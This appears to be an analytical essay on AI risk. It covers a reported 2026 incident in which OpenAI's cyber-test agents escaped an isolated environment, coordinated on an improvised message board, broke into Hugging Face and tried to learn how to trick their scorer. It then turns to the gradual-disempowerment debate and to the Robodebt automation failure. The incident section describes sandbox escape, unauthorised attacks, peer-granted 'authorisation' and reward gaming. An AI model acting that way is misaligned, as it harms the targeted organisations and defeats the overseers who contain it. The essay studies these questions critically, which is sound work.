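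The top level is hard to identify in practice. Ordinary coding agents write and run code, and they fall outside the proposed ban only because Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints". A system's level then depends on whether its constraints hold, which the developer may learn only when they fail. The scale also does not account for the stakes, so a code-writing agent on a disconnected laptop ranks above a multi-step agent with access to a hospital's records.

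Timaite and Castelle criticise this paper too, for assuming that a machine could become fully autonomous. But the paper shows that a critic can doubt that AI systems have agency and still regard their autonomy as real and dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet, and also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, though no person had told them to do so.

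METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

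Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than stealing the answers, as first reported. The agents could already produce the hidden data by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

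Transcripts that OpenAI and METR later quoted are hard to reconcile with an early Fortune (2026) article, which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and found a reason to continue. Another held back until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it took for authorisation. Some refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to disguise the cheating from the scorer.

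This evidence has limits. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent what caused its actions, as Timaite and Castelle would point out.

One reading of the incident emphasises what the agents did. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in cyber operations by language models.

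The other reading emphasises OpenAI's failure to contain its product. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) accept that agents can run for a long time without anyone approving each action, but deny that the agents' outputs reflect any machine intent or agency. They reconstruct 64 days of decisions at OpenAI. On 26 May, staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and did not shut it down. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 29 July, more than two weeks after the break-in, it still found a copy of the model running.

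OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. It says that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, one part of the company did not know what another had seen, which is still a failure of management. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets the company escape responsibility and makes its product seem unstoppable, when "they just didn't do the basics". A Lawfare commentary makes a similar complaint, that the apology "doubles as an advertisement".

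Some people accept parts of both readings. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also writing in Fortune (2026), describes thousands of autonomous actions inside Hugging Face and blames a gap in policy. No existing rules on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to tell anyone what its unreleased models had done.

### What could separate the two readings

If the incident was an ordinary failure of safeguards, ordinary safeguards should have prevented it. OpenAI's later tests suggest that they might have. The instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These results support Nguyen and colleagues' claim that there is no evidence that anyone would have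 been unable to control the agents. But OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards and by then knew what to look for. It had also tested the isolated environment beforehand, yet the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so "the basics" may not have been enough.

If the agents' surroundings alone explained their conduct, different models in the same tests should have behaved alike. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, and says an unreleased model was primarily responsible. That suggests the models differed, but we would need to know how many agents OpenAI launched with each model to be sure.

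Any such difference would probably also be traceable to OpenAI, which trained both models. The company found that out-of-bounds probing and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that training had reinforced the probing. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and into how training and deployment produced them. Nguyen and colleagues fear that inquiries that start with a model's behaviour will help the company present the incident as novel and unforeseeable. But an investigation into training would have to examine what the company chose to reward. Good evidence that models of this kind break out when they face impossible tasks would also make it harder for the next company to claim that it was surprised by a similar incident.

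In July 2026 the agents broke out without instructions to do so, but the company had also left safeguards off, so it is impossible to tell from the incident whether the agents' conduct or the missing safeguards mattered more. An escape from a company that had every standard safeguard running and acted on every alert would be a cleaner test, because it would be hard to describe as a conventional safety failure. Conversely, if agents with impossible tasks and weak safeguards usually stopped and reported the problem, there would be less reason to worry about their conduct.

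Both sides accept that the agents ran unchecked, and nobody claims they had authority to attack Hugging Face. Neither reading requires the agents to have had goals of their own. The security specialist Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, agrees that the model kept the objective its engineers had given it, but finds it deeply misleading to say that it didn't go rogue. He compares the incident to a classic thought experiment in which an AI is dangerous even though it keeps its original objective.

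Some agents departed from their own tasks, and even risked failing them, to gather information for other agents. This is the best evidence that the agents had goals OpenAI had not set, but they seem to have picked up those goals from one another's messages. OpenAI treats this as a failure to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The two sides disagree mainly about responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues deny that the agents had any intent, partly because they expect OpenAI to benefit if investigators believe the agents did. But in Chan and colleagues' example, an employer remains liable for an employee who acts intentionally. The two sides also have a smaller factual disagreement about how much goal-seeking behaviour would persist under good safeguards. A person can hold OpenAI fully responsible for the break-in and still think that its agents need much stronger containment than ordinary software.

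## What the gradual disempowerment argument assumes

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence even if each AI system did more or less what its owner wanted. This danger doesn't require an event like the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents did something nobody had asked them to do. Their paper appeared in January 2025, and a version followed at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

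If the argument does not require machines to disobey, a critic cannot answer it by denying that machines have goals. The argument may still depend on other assumptions that the critic rejects.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues claim that large systems such as markets and governments currently produce mostly what people want, though a footnote adds that they do not mean these systems are just. They claim this is partly because people deliberately steer the systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human labour and thought, which limits how far they can go against human interests. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has yet done without it.

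Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and the workers' spending guides what other firms produce. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors stresses that a bureaucracy can do only what humans think of and human staff are willing to carry out. For example, a minister who orders the police to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to obey. The paper draws a comparison with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them.

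According to the argument, both means of influence will weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. People without wages have less to spend. A state that taxes AI companies and employs AI officials has less to fear from its citizens, even if elected politicians still sign the laws. And where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. For instance, a website that earns money from misleading headlines could use AI to test thousands of them in an hour.

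Kulveit and colleagues also claim that companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence law and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. If the economy, the state and culture all drift the same way, they expect people to end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive. They call this an existential catastrophe because the loss would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it, so depending on AI is not enough.

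### What each claim needs from AI

The claims differ a good deal in what they require. "Agency" here again means having goals of one's own.

| Claim | High capability | Autonomy | Agency | Misaligned AI systems | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions mostly serve people today | No | No | No | No | No |
| They do so partly because they need human work | No | No | No | No | No |
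| Replacing that work weakens people's influence | Yes, across many kinds of work | Yes, though people may keep some role | No | No | No |
| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Only at the task rewarded | Some | No | No, the incentive does the harm | No |
| Losses in one system spread to the others | No more than the first loss required | No more than the first loss required | No | No | Faster than institutions correct themselves |
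| People lose nearly all influence for good | Yes, in almost all functions | Yes, including over major decisions | No, unless AI systems come to own themselves | Disputed | Faster than people can reverse the loss |

Much of this would still be true if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Bender, for example, could accept that governments depend on human staff and that media companies profit from rubbish. She would object to the claim that AI can replace human work so widely, and to the conclusion that depends on it.

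*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence that AI needs for a gradual loss of control as "variable". That suits the middle of the argument. But the flowchart in the same paper, which follows the scenario of an AI-dominated economy, ends with people out of economically viable jobs and unable to afford what they need to survive, and reaching that point takes far more competence than starting towards it. (Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up until society breaks down, asks less of the technology.)

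The argument can also hold if AI systems start with little autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants distort the values expressed in the teams' work, economically important work could drift away from what people care about even though a person still approves all of it.

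### A gradual path to a demanding end point

Kulveit and colleagues present a scenario without sudden jumps in capability, but it still assumes large gains by the end. The summary of the ICML version says that the main cause will be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Machines would have to take over everything a worker does, for nearly every kind of worker, and much of what friends do as well. To be competitive, they would also have to do this at a low enough cost, and a system that needs constant checking may cost more than the person it replaces.

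A reader who doubts that AI will ever reach this point has reason to doubt the conclusion, whether progress is fast or slow. If Hanna and Bender are right to be sceptical about AGI, the full scenario won't happen, though the partial losses of influence along the way still could.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, and that the process might take only a few years. Steady technical progress also does not guarantee steady social change. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) allows for two outcomes as AI improves smoothly. In one, firms reduce their share of human workers little by little. In the other, the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, and a small improvement that makes machine production cheaper drives the all-human firms out of business. Workers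 at an all-human firm might see few warning signs there before it closed.

### An illustration of substitution

How much people lose depends on whether machine work replaces human work or makes it more valuable. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that output Y combines human work H and machine work M:

Y = (H^r + M^r)^(1/r)

If buyers pay for each kind of work according to what a little more of it would add to output, the human share of income is H^r / (H^r + M^r), where H is the amount of human work and M is the amount of machine work. The value of r describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. They are interchangeable at r = 1, while output requires both when r is below zero. Suppose H stays at 1 while M grows from 1 to 100.

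| r | M | Human share of income | Human income | Output lost if all people stop working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (easy substitution) | 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 0.5 (easy substitution) | 100 | about 9% | 11 | about 17% |
| -1 (each needs the other) | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| -1 (each needs the other) | 100 | about 99% | 0.98 | 100% |

The same hundredfold growth in machine work reduces the human share to almost nothing in one economy and raises it to almost everything in the other. (Income figures can be compared only within the same r.) Translation might resemble the first case if customers will accept either a person's version or a machine's. Contracts that a lawyer has to sign resemble the second, because a hundred times as many drafts are worth little without more signatures.

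The number of machines and its growth rate therefore cannot settle the argument. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that machines can easily substitute for people in almost every function, including those where people are now the bottleneck. Whether they can depends partly on capability and partly on law and taste, such as whether courts accept a machine's signature. Using a single r for the whole economy is a simplification, and r could rise as AI systems learn to do the tasks that hold them back.

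Some models assume their conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives the decline of human economic power from the assumption that human wages fall exponentially as machine labour grows. The decline follows from that assumption, but the assumed fall in wages already accounts for most of it.

Human income also rises in both of the economies above, from 2 to 11 in the first, and it doesn't fall for any value of r up to 1 while H stays fixed. The formula can therefore produce what the paper calls relative disempowerment, where people grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, but not absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment requires a further mechanism, such as machines bidding up the price of land and energy.

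In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter named Ryan estimated that feeding everyone costs around 1% of world output and would cost relatively less in a much richer economy. Another commenter replied that the comparison should be between companies, since investors will prefer the one that spends nothing on people. They can both be right, because a society can easily afford something that none of its companies has a reason to pay for. Someone with influence over the state would then have to get the companies taxed.

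### Income and influence

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* defines human economic power as the share of labour income that goes to people. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed critique of the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their owners. The 9% in the example is then the workers' share, and humanity as a whole still receives 100%, though it may be very unevenly divided.

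The last column of the example is closer to the paper's sense of dependence. In the economy with easy substitution, a general strike cuts output by 75% at first but later by only about 17%, although the strikers have become more than five times richer. If neither kind of work can produce anything without the other, a strike always stops all production. People may have a comfortable income but gain little power from withholding their work, like the citizens of a generous oil state.

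People can also own things without controlling them. Jan Kulveit, in his reply to Davidson, mentions Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a good deal of say over the money. Today's king has almost none, though the revenue is still called his. AI systems might similarly collect income in the name of human owners who have little say in how it is used.

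Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power subtly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The same participant thought a different part of that history was closer to the paper's account of culture, since most of the best writers were commoners, and they persuaded some aristocrats to give up power. In both versions, power went to other people, so the example shows how someone can keep a title after losing real control, but not how humanity as a whole could lose control.

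People can also have more influence than their income would suggest. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that affect right-wing debate in the United States and, he says, even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so those systems would not be much like independent account holders.

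Nobody has yet made this richer idea of influence measurable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within the military. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list as a research question the difference between AI that adds to human abilities and AI that displaces human influence.

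### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

According to Kulveit and colleagues, society can drift away from human interests while every AI system pursues its local goal. For example, a delivery company's software cuts costs, a news feed holds attention, and a tax office's model raises revenue, but none of these systems is tasked with ensuring that people keep a say. Kulveit and colleagues also make stronger assumptions, namely that AI labour may become too fast and complex for people to oversee and that some AI systems may come to own themselves.

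Losing oversight does little harm to an owner whose systems reliably serve her. Most people with a pension, for example, don't know what their fund is buying this week. The loss harms the owner seriously only if the systems are misaligned or she cannot find out whether they are. The passage on oversight therefore assumes either some misalignment or a lack of assurance against it.

If AI systems owned themselves, they could receive income that would otherwise go to human owners, without any system disobeying anyone. But a legislature or a court would first have to let an AI system hold property, and the system would have to keep the money or spend it on something other than what people want. Davidson doesn't see why competition would push anyone to allow this, because an owner can compete just as well by letting AI earn money on her behalf without supervision. Another critic, in the LessWrong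 discussion, argued that three conditions make the scenario unlikely: AI that is aligned well enough to prevent egregious lying, no strong rights for AI systems, and no hot global war. The author who replied expected the condition about rights to fail first.

Most people would lose influence if employers and states stopped needing them. This part of the argument does not depend on either passage, and the claim that the argument needs no misaligned AI holds up here. The passages matter when the argument extends the loss to everyone, including the owners of AI companies and heads of government.

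"Gradual Disempowerment" has a better argument for these people, though it is clearer in the authors' replies than in the paper. Organisations deploy most AI, and their leaders have less control over them than they seem to. A chief executive gets money and status from the company but often ends up serving it. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the state as an institution, perhaps no particular person has real power over it. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why the humans in office would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asks why an AI faithful to the state would abandon the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

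Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the scenario still holds if "aligned" means doing what the developer wants and approves, without settling conflicts among those wants in an egregiously bad way. He accepts that the scenario fails if alignment means carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection. In the same exchange, a co-author said his "true objection" was that safe systems will perform much worse than unsafe ones. Developers might then know how to align AI, but competition would stop them from doing it. This may well be the most likely version of the scenario, but it involves misaligned AI.

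Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. He guesses that a future in which technical alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes "very rough" and gives no calculation for the factor of ten. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the related argument that AGI which faithfully serves some humans would give them unparalleled power over the rest. For people without company shares or political office, there may be little practical difference between that outcome and the disempowerment of everyone, and sociotechnical critics have warned about such concentration of power for years.

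Davidson also made the strongest case he could for the paper, and found it more convincing than he expected. He supposes that AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and that deploying them brings a large competitive advantage. People come to tolerate AI that spends resources on things of no value to anyone, and adopt beliefs that justify this. Firms sell flattering assistants because truthful ones sell badly. Without the misalignment, firms would still have reasons to sell flattering assistants, but he doubts that market pressure against truthful AI would be strong enough to suppress every warning.

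### The objection from aligned assistants

Ryan, the commenter who made the estimate about food, raised a broader objection to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that if developers can build, at little extra cost, an AI that faithfully serves one person, then presidents, board members and shareholders would ask it whether they were about to lose their power, and it would tell them. A selfish wish to stay in charge would be enough, even if they did not care about humanity or cooperate with one another. He does not believe that powerful people would wait to ask for advice until the organisations they run had already deluded them.

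The paper's answer is that pressures in each system weaken the defences in the others. People who see their economic position slipping might turn to the state or to public opinion for protection, but the companies that gain from replacing them will be using their growing wealth to influence both. This explains why good advice might not save an ordinary citizen, who can know what is happening and still be outvoted. It doesn't explain as well why good advice might not save the companies' owners, since they have the influence.

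In the discussion, one author argued that asking for advice will be too slow, because an organisation that waits hours for humans to deliberate will lose to one whose AI can simulate a meeting in seconds. Ryan replied that he was not proposing to wait. He said an owner could hand every decision to an AI that served her faithfully and still decide how to spend the profits.

Steve Byrnes, another participant, had a different worry, which he called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack, because they may prefer not to hear it. He imagined a race in which firms cut back oversight of AI. If half the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. This argument applies to problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation, but it gives less reason to think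 that the people who listened to their assistants would lose their own wealth or office.

The authors are themselves unsure. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them says that even fully aligned personal representatives may fail to solve important collective action problems. He says the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. His example is an arms race between local governments, each with its own AGI diplomats. The diplomats might find a settlement that humans would have missed, but they might also compete to make threats they cannot withdraw, and the less sophisticated side might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later.

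Davidson expects top leaders to cooperate because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. He finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the leading AI companies would all lose power while truthful AI was warning them. A co-author answered that cooperation creates a surplus, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it. He added that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone, but only if some leaders care little about what comes after them, and there are enough of them that the others have to follow or fall behind.

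Ryan and one of the paper's authors traced part of their disagreement to whether keeping humans in charge reduces a group's resources once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources and only one insists on human control. If that group loses a tenth of its resources once, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 47% of the total. If it grows at 8% a year while the other grows at 10%, its share falls to about 29% after fifty years and under 3% after two hundred. The permanent difference in growth makes the loss gradual and hard to stop. Nobody has measured how much human control would slow growth for the kind of AI both sides have in mind.

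### Institutions that are already weak

Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions work fairly well at first and decline as a result of relying on AI. The decline may have started earlier, which matters because a warning from an AI assistant is useful only if somebody can act on it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy bands also rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only a rough guide to political judgement, but it matters for following a complicated argument about AI.

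Weak institutions and poor public judgement would then be preconditions of disempowerment as well as consequences of it, and remedies that rely on voters and regulators would be weaker from the start. This would partly support the paper's argument, because gradual disempowerment would be easier to start and harder to stop. But it would also mean that people have less influence to lose to AI than the paper assumes, and that causes much older than AI are partly to blame.

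Subramanyam Sahoo has extended the original argument in two papers. One of them, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), adds the loss of human skill to the causal chain. In this account, people are slower than AI, so organisations delegate more to it, human abilities fade from disuse, and resistance becomes harder. Like the original argument, this one includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and little that makes them better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the same fault with gradual scenarios that leave out social resistance.

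In *Memetic Capture* (2026), Sahoo argues that the process starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values by which they govern the economy and the state. If so, the argument could assume much less capability in the early stages, since people who came to believe that handing decisions to machines was right or inevitable might do so before the machines were better at making them. A co-author of the original paper told Davidson that the spread of such beliefs was the version that concerned him most. As evidence, *Memetic Capture* says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it supports these large claims with a single reference from 2014. Even if the claims are true, people who delegated too early to poor systems could notice the bad results and take the work back, provided enough of them still knew how to do it.

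Two other models suggest why they might not. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI displaces workers early in their careers, so fewer of them become experts who can verify its output, and organisations come to rely on AI to monitor AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill directly. It cites a study in which endoscopists who had used AI assistance for 12 weeks then found 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. In its equations, human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's own scale, then collapses into dependence that is hard to reverse. The threshold comes from the equations and their settings, and nobody has observed it in a real workforce. The model also predicts that people would keep most of their skill if they did 20% of tasks without AI, which an employer could test at modest cost.

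## Structural harm from simple or unreliable systems

Models of lost skill rest on the assumption that AI becomes good enough for people to rely on. But organisations also hand decisions to systems that are not good enough, and even a very simple system can do a lot of damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare, and its central calculation was simple division.

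A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the calculation. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. The welfare department's software compared these totals with what people had declared and asked them to go online to explain any discrepancy. If somebody did not reply, or only confirmed the total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment wherever this average was higher than the income allowed on full benefit.

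Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other thirteen fortnights. She truthfully declares no income in those fortnights, so she is paid the correct amount and owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of the thirteen fortnights and bills her for $5,850. The 10% penalty that the department added brings the bill to $6,435.

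Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the period, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme's data, told ANU Reporter that he warned about averaging in 2017 and remembered thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The Australian parliamentary committee report *Introduction and background* says the department had "outsourced" the time-consuming work of checking to recipients.

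Many of them could not do it. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and it sent letters to old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so it was predictable that silence would be counted as agreement in most cases. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

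The government eventually wrote off $1.751 billion in debts and refunded the $746 million that about 381,000 people had paid towards them. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the findings by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes the Commission's statement that a number of people with alleged debts died by suicide.

### Why correction took years

Officials had good reason to doubt the scheme before it started. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and in February 2015 ministers were told in a memo that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and included a false statement that officials would not change how they assessed income. The Commission calculated from the pilot results that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce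 debts that were probably inaccurate.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. A long-serving employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The social services department sent him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging but left out the earlier one against it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He then reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme.

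Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everybody else's income, which was easier because nobody published the decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that commissioned the advice never had it finalised. Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, and in November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on the tax data.

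Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of roughly 1.15 million reviews took place after the start of 2017, when the problems were already public. The government that wrote the response had an interest in blaming its predecessors from the rival party, but it took the figures from an exhibit in the inquiry.

### What the software contributed

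Robodebt's software had no goals and did not learn. The Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as a set of rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". But from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. The scheme could also raise a debt against people who did not reply.

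Officers had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the agreement of the person concerned. It did much less harm when somebody first checked whether it fitted the case. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did". The harm came from delegation, an organisation's decision to let a system settle a question, and did not require the system to have much capability or any agency.

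In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and blames people for misjudging what the machine could do. This may be true of some of those involved, but lawyers and staff had warned senior officials, and there had been warning signs in the pilot. The Commission also describes intense pressure to deliver savings. The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt therefore shows that delegating to a system with little capability can do great harm, but it is weaker evidence that overconfidence in machines causes delegation.

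The case also fits poorly with the use of "structural" to mean that nobody was to blame. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion, and referred individuals for possible civil and criminal proceedings. More honest officials might have stopped the scheme in 2015 or 2017, though they would have faced the same pressure to find savings.

### When belief in a machine is enough

A manager who buys an AI system has to decide how much work to give it before knowing how well it will perform. The decision depends on what the manager believes about the system, and much of that belief comes from the seller.

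Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 calls a day, and each costs $6 when a person answers it. A voice bot that answers every call first costs $1 a call and passes the ones it cannot resolve to staff. If it resolves 200, staff handle a fifth fewer calls, and the daily cost falls by about 3%, from $6,000 to $5,800.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), call a technology "so-so" when it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which leaves people with more to spend and so creates demand for labour elsewhere. A so-so technology takes the tasks but lowers costs too little to create much of that demand, so on their account it can be worse for workers than an excellent one.

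Critics such as Bender make the stronger claim that employers replace people with systems that do the job worse. In the call centre, this could happen if the manager believed a sales pitch that the bot would resolve 700 calls and dismissed seven in ten of the staff. The remaining staff could answer 300 calls, but 800 callers would still need a person, so 500 of them would reach nobody. The accounts would still show the daily cost of $2,800 that the manager had hoped for, because the burden of the failure would fall on the callers. Robodebt's projected savings depended on a similar transfer of work to recipients. The savings never reached the promised level, partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff.

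Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and accepted that the jobs had not been redundant. The case involved few jobs, and it doesn't establish whether the bank believed a vendor's claims or simply planned badly. But the bank reversed its decision within weeks, whereas reversing Robodebt took years. Unanswered calls soon become a problem for the bank itself, and its staff had a union to take up their case. Robodebt's errors brought in money for the government, and the people who paid were mostly poor and had to contest the errors individually.

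Jedlička discusses the sociological principle that people act on their interpretation of a situation, so a false belief can have real consequences. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Exaggerated statements about AI also have real consequences, but they don't become true in the same way. When a department uses software to judge claims because it wrongly believes the software can do so, the software still judges them poorly.

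Hype can thus be one of the causes of structural risk. A critic who shows that a product doesn't work has shown that it won't outcompete people on merit, but employers and governments may still hand decisions to it, and the harm may be greater because it doesn't work. Structural-risk researchers have a practical reason to welcome the debunking of sales claims, since a manager who doubts those claims is less likely to dismiss staff.

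### How lesser harms might accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an existential risk that begins with harms of this size. In her accumulative scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, AI contributes to manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Each harm weakens the institutions that would normally contain the others. Eventually the harms converge, and a sequence of failures causes society to collapse irreversibly.

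Her scenario does not depend on several assumptions that critics reject. No single system has to become far more intelligent than people or seize control, and machines do not have to outperform people in almost every role, as they eventually do in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But the scenario still requires AI that manipulates people effectively, helps attackers and makes mass surveillance cheap, and some of the security threats require much more capable software than Robodebt's. AI must also be widely used, and institutions must be unable to repair the damage as fast as it occurs.

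That last condition does much of the work. As an illustration, let D be the damage to a country's institutions on a scale from 0 to 100, and let new harms add a points a year. Repair depends both on how much there is to fix and on how much of the system still functions:

yearly change in D = a − 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100)

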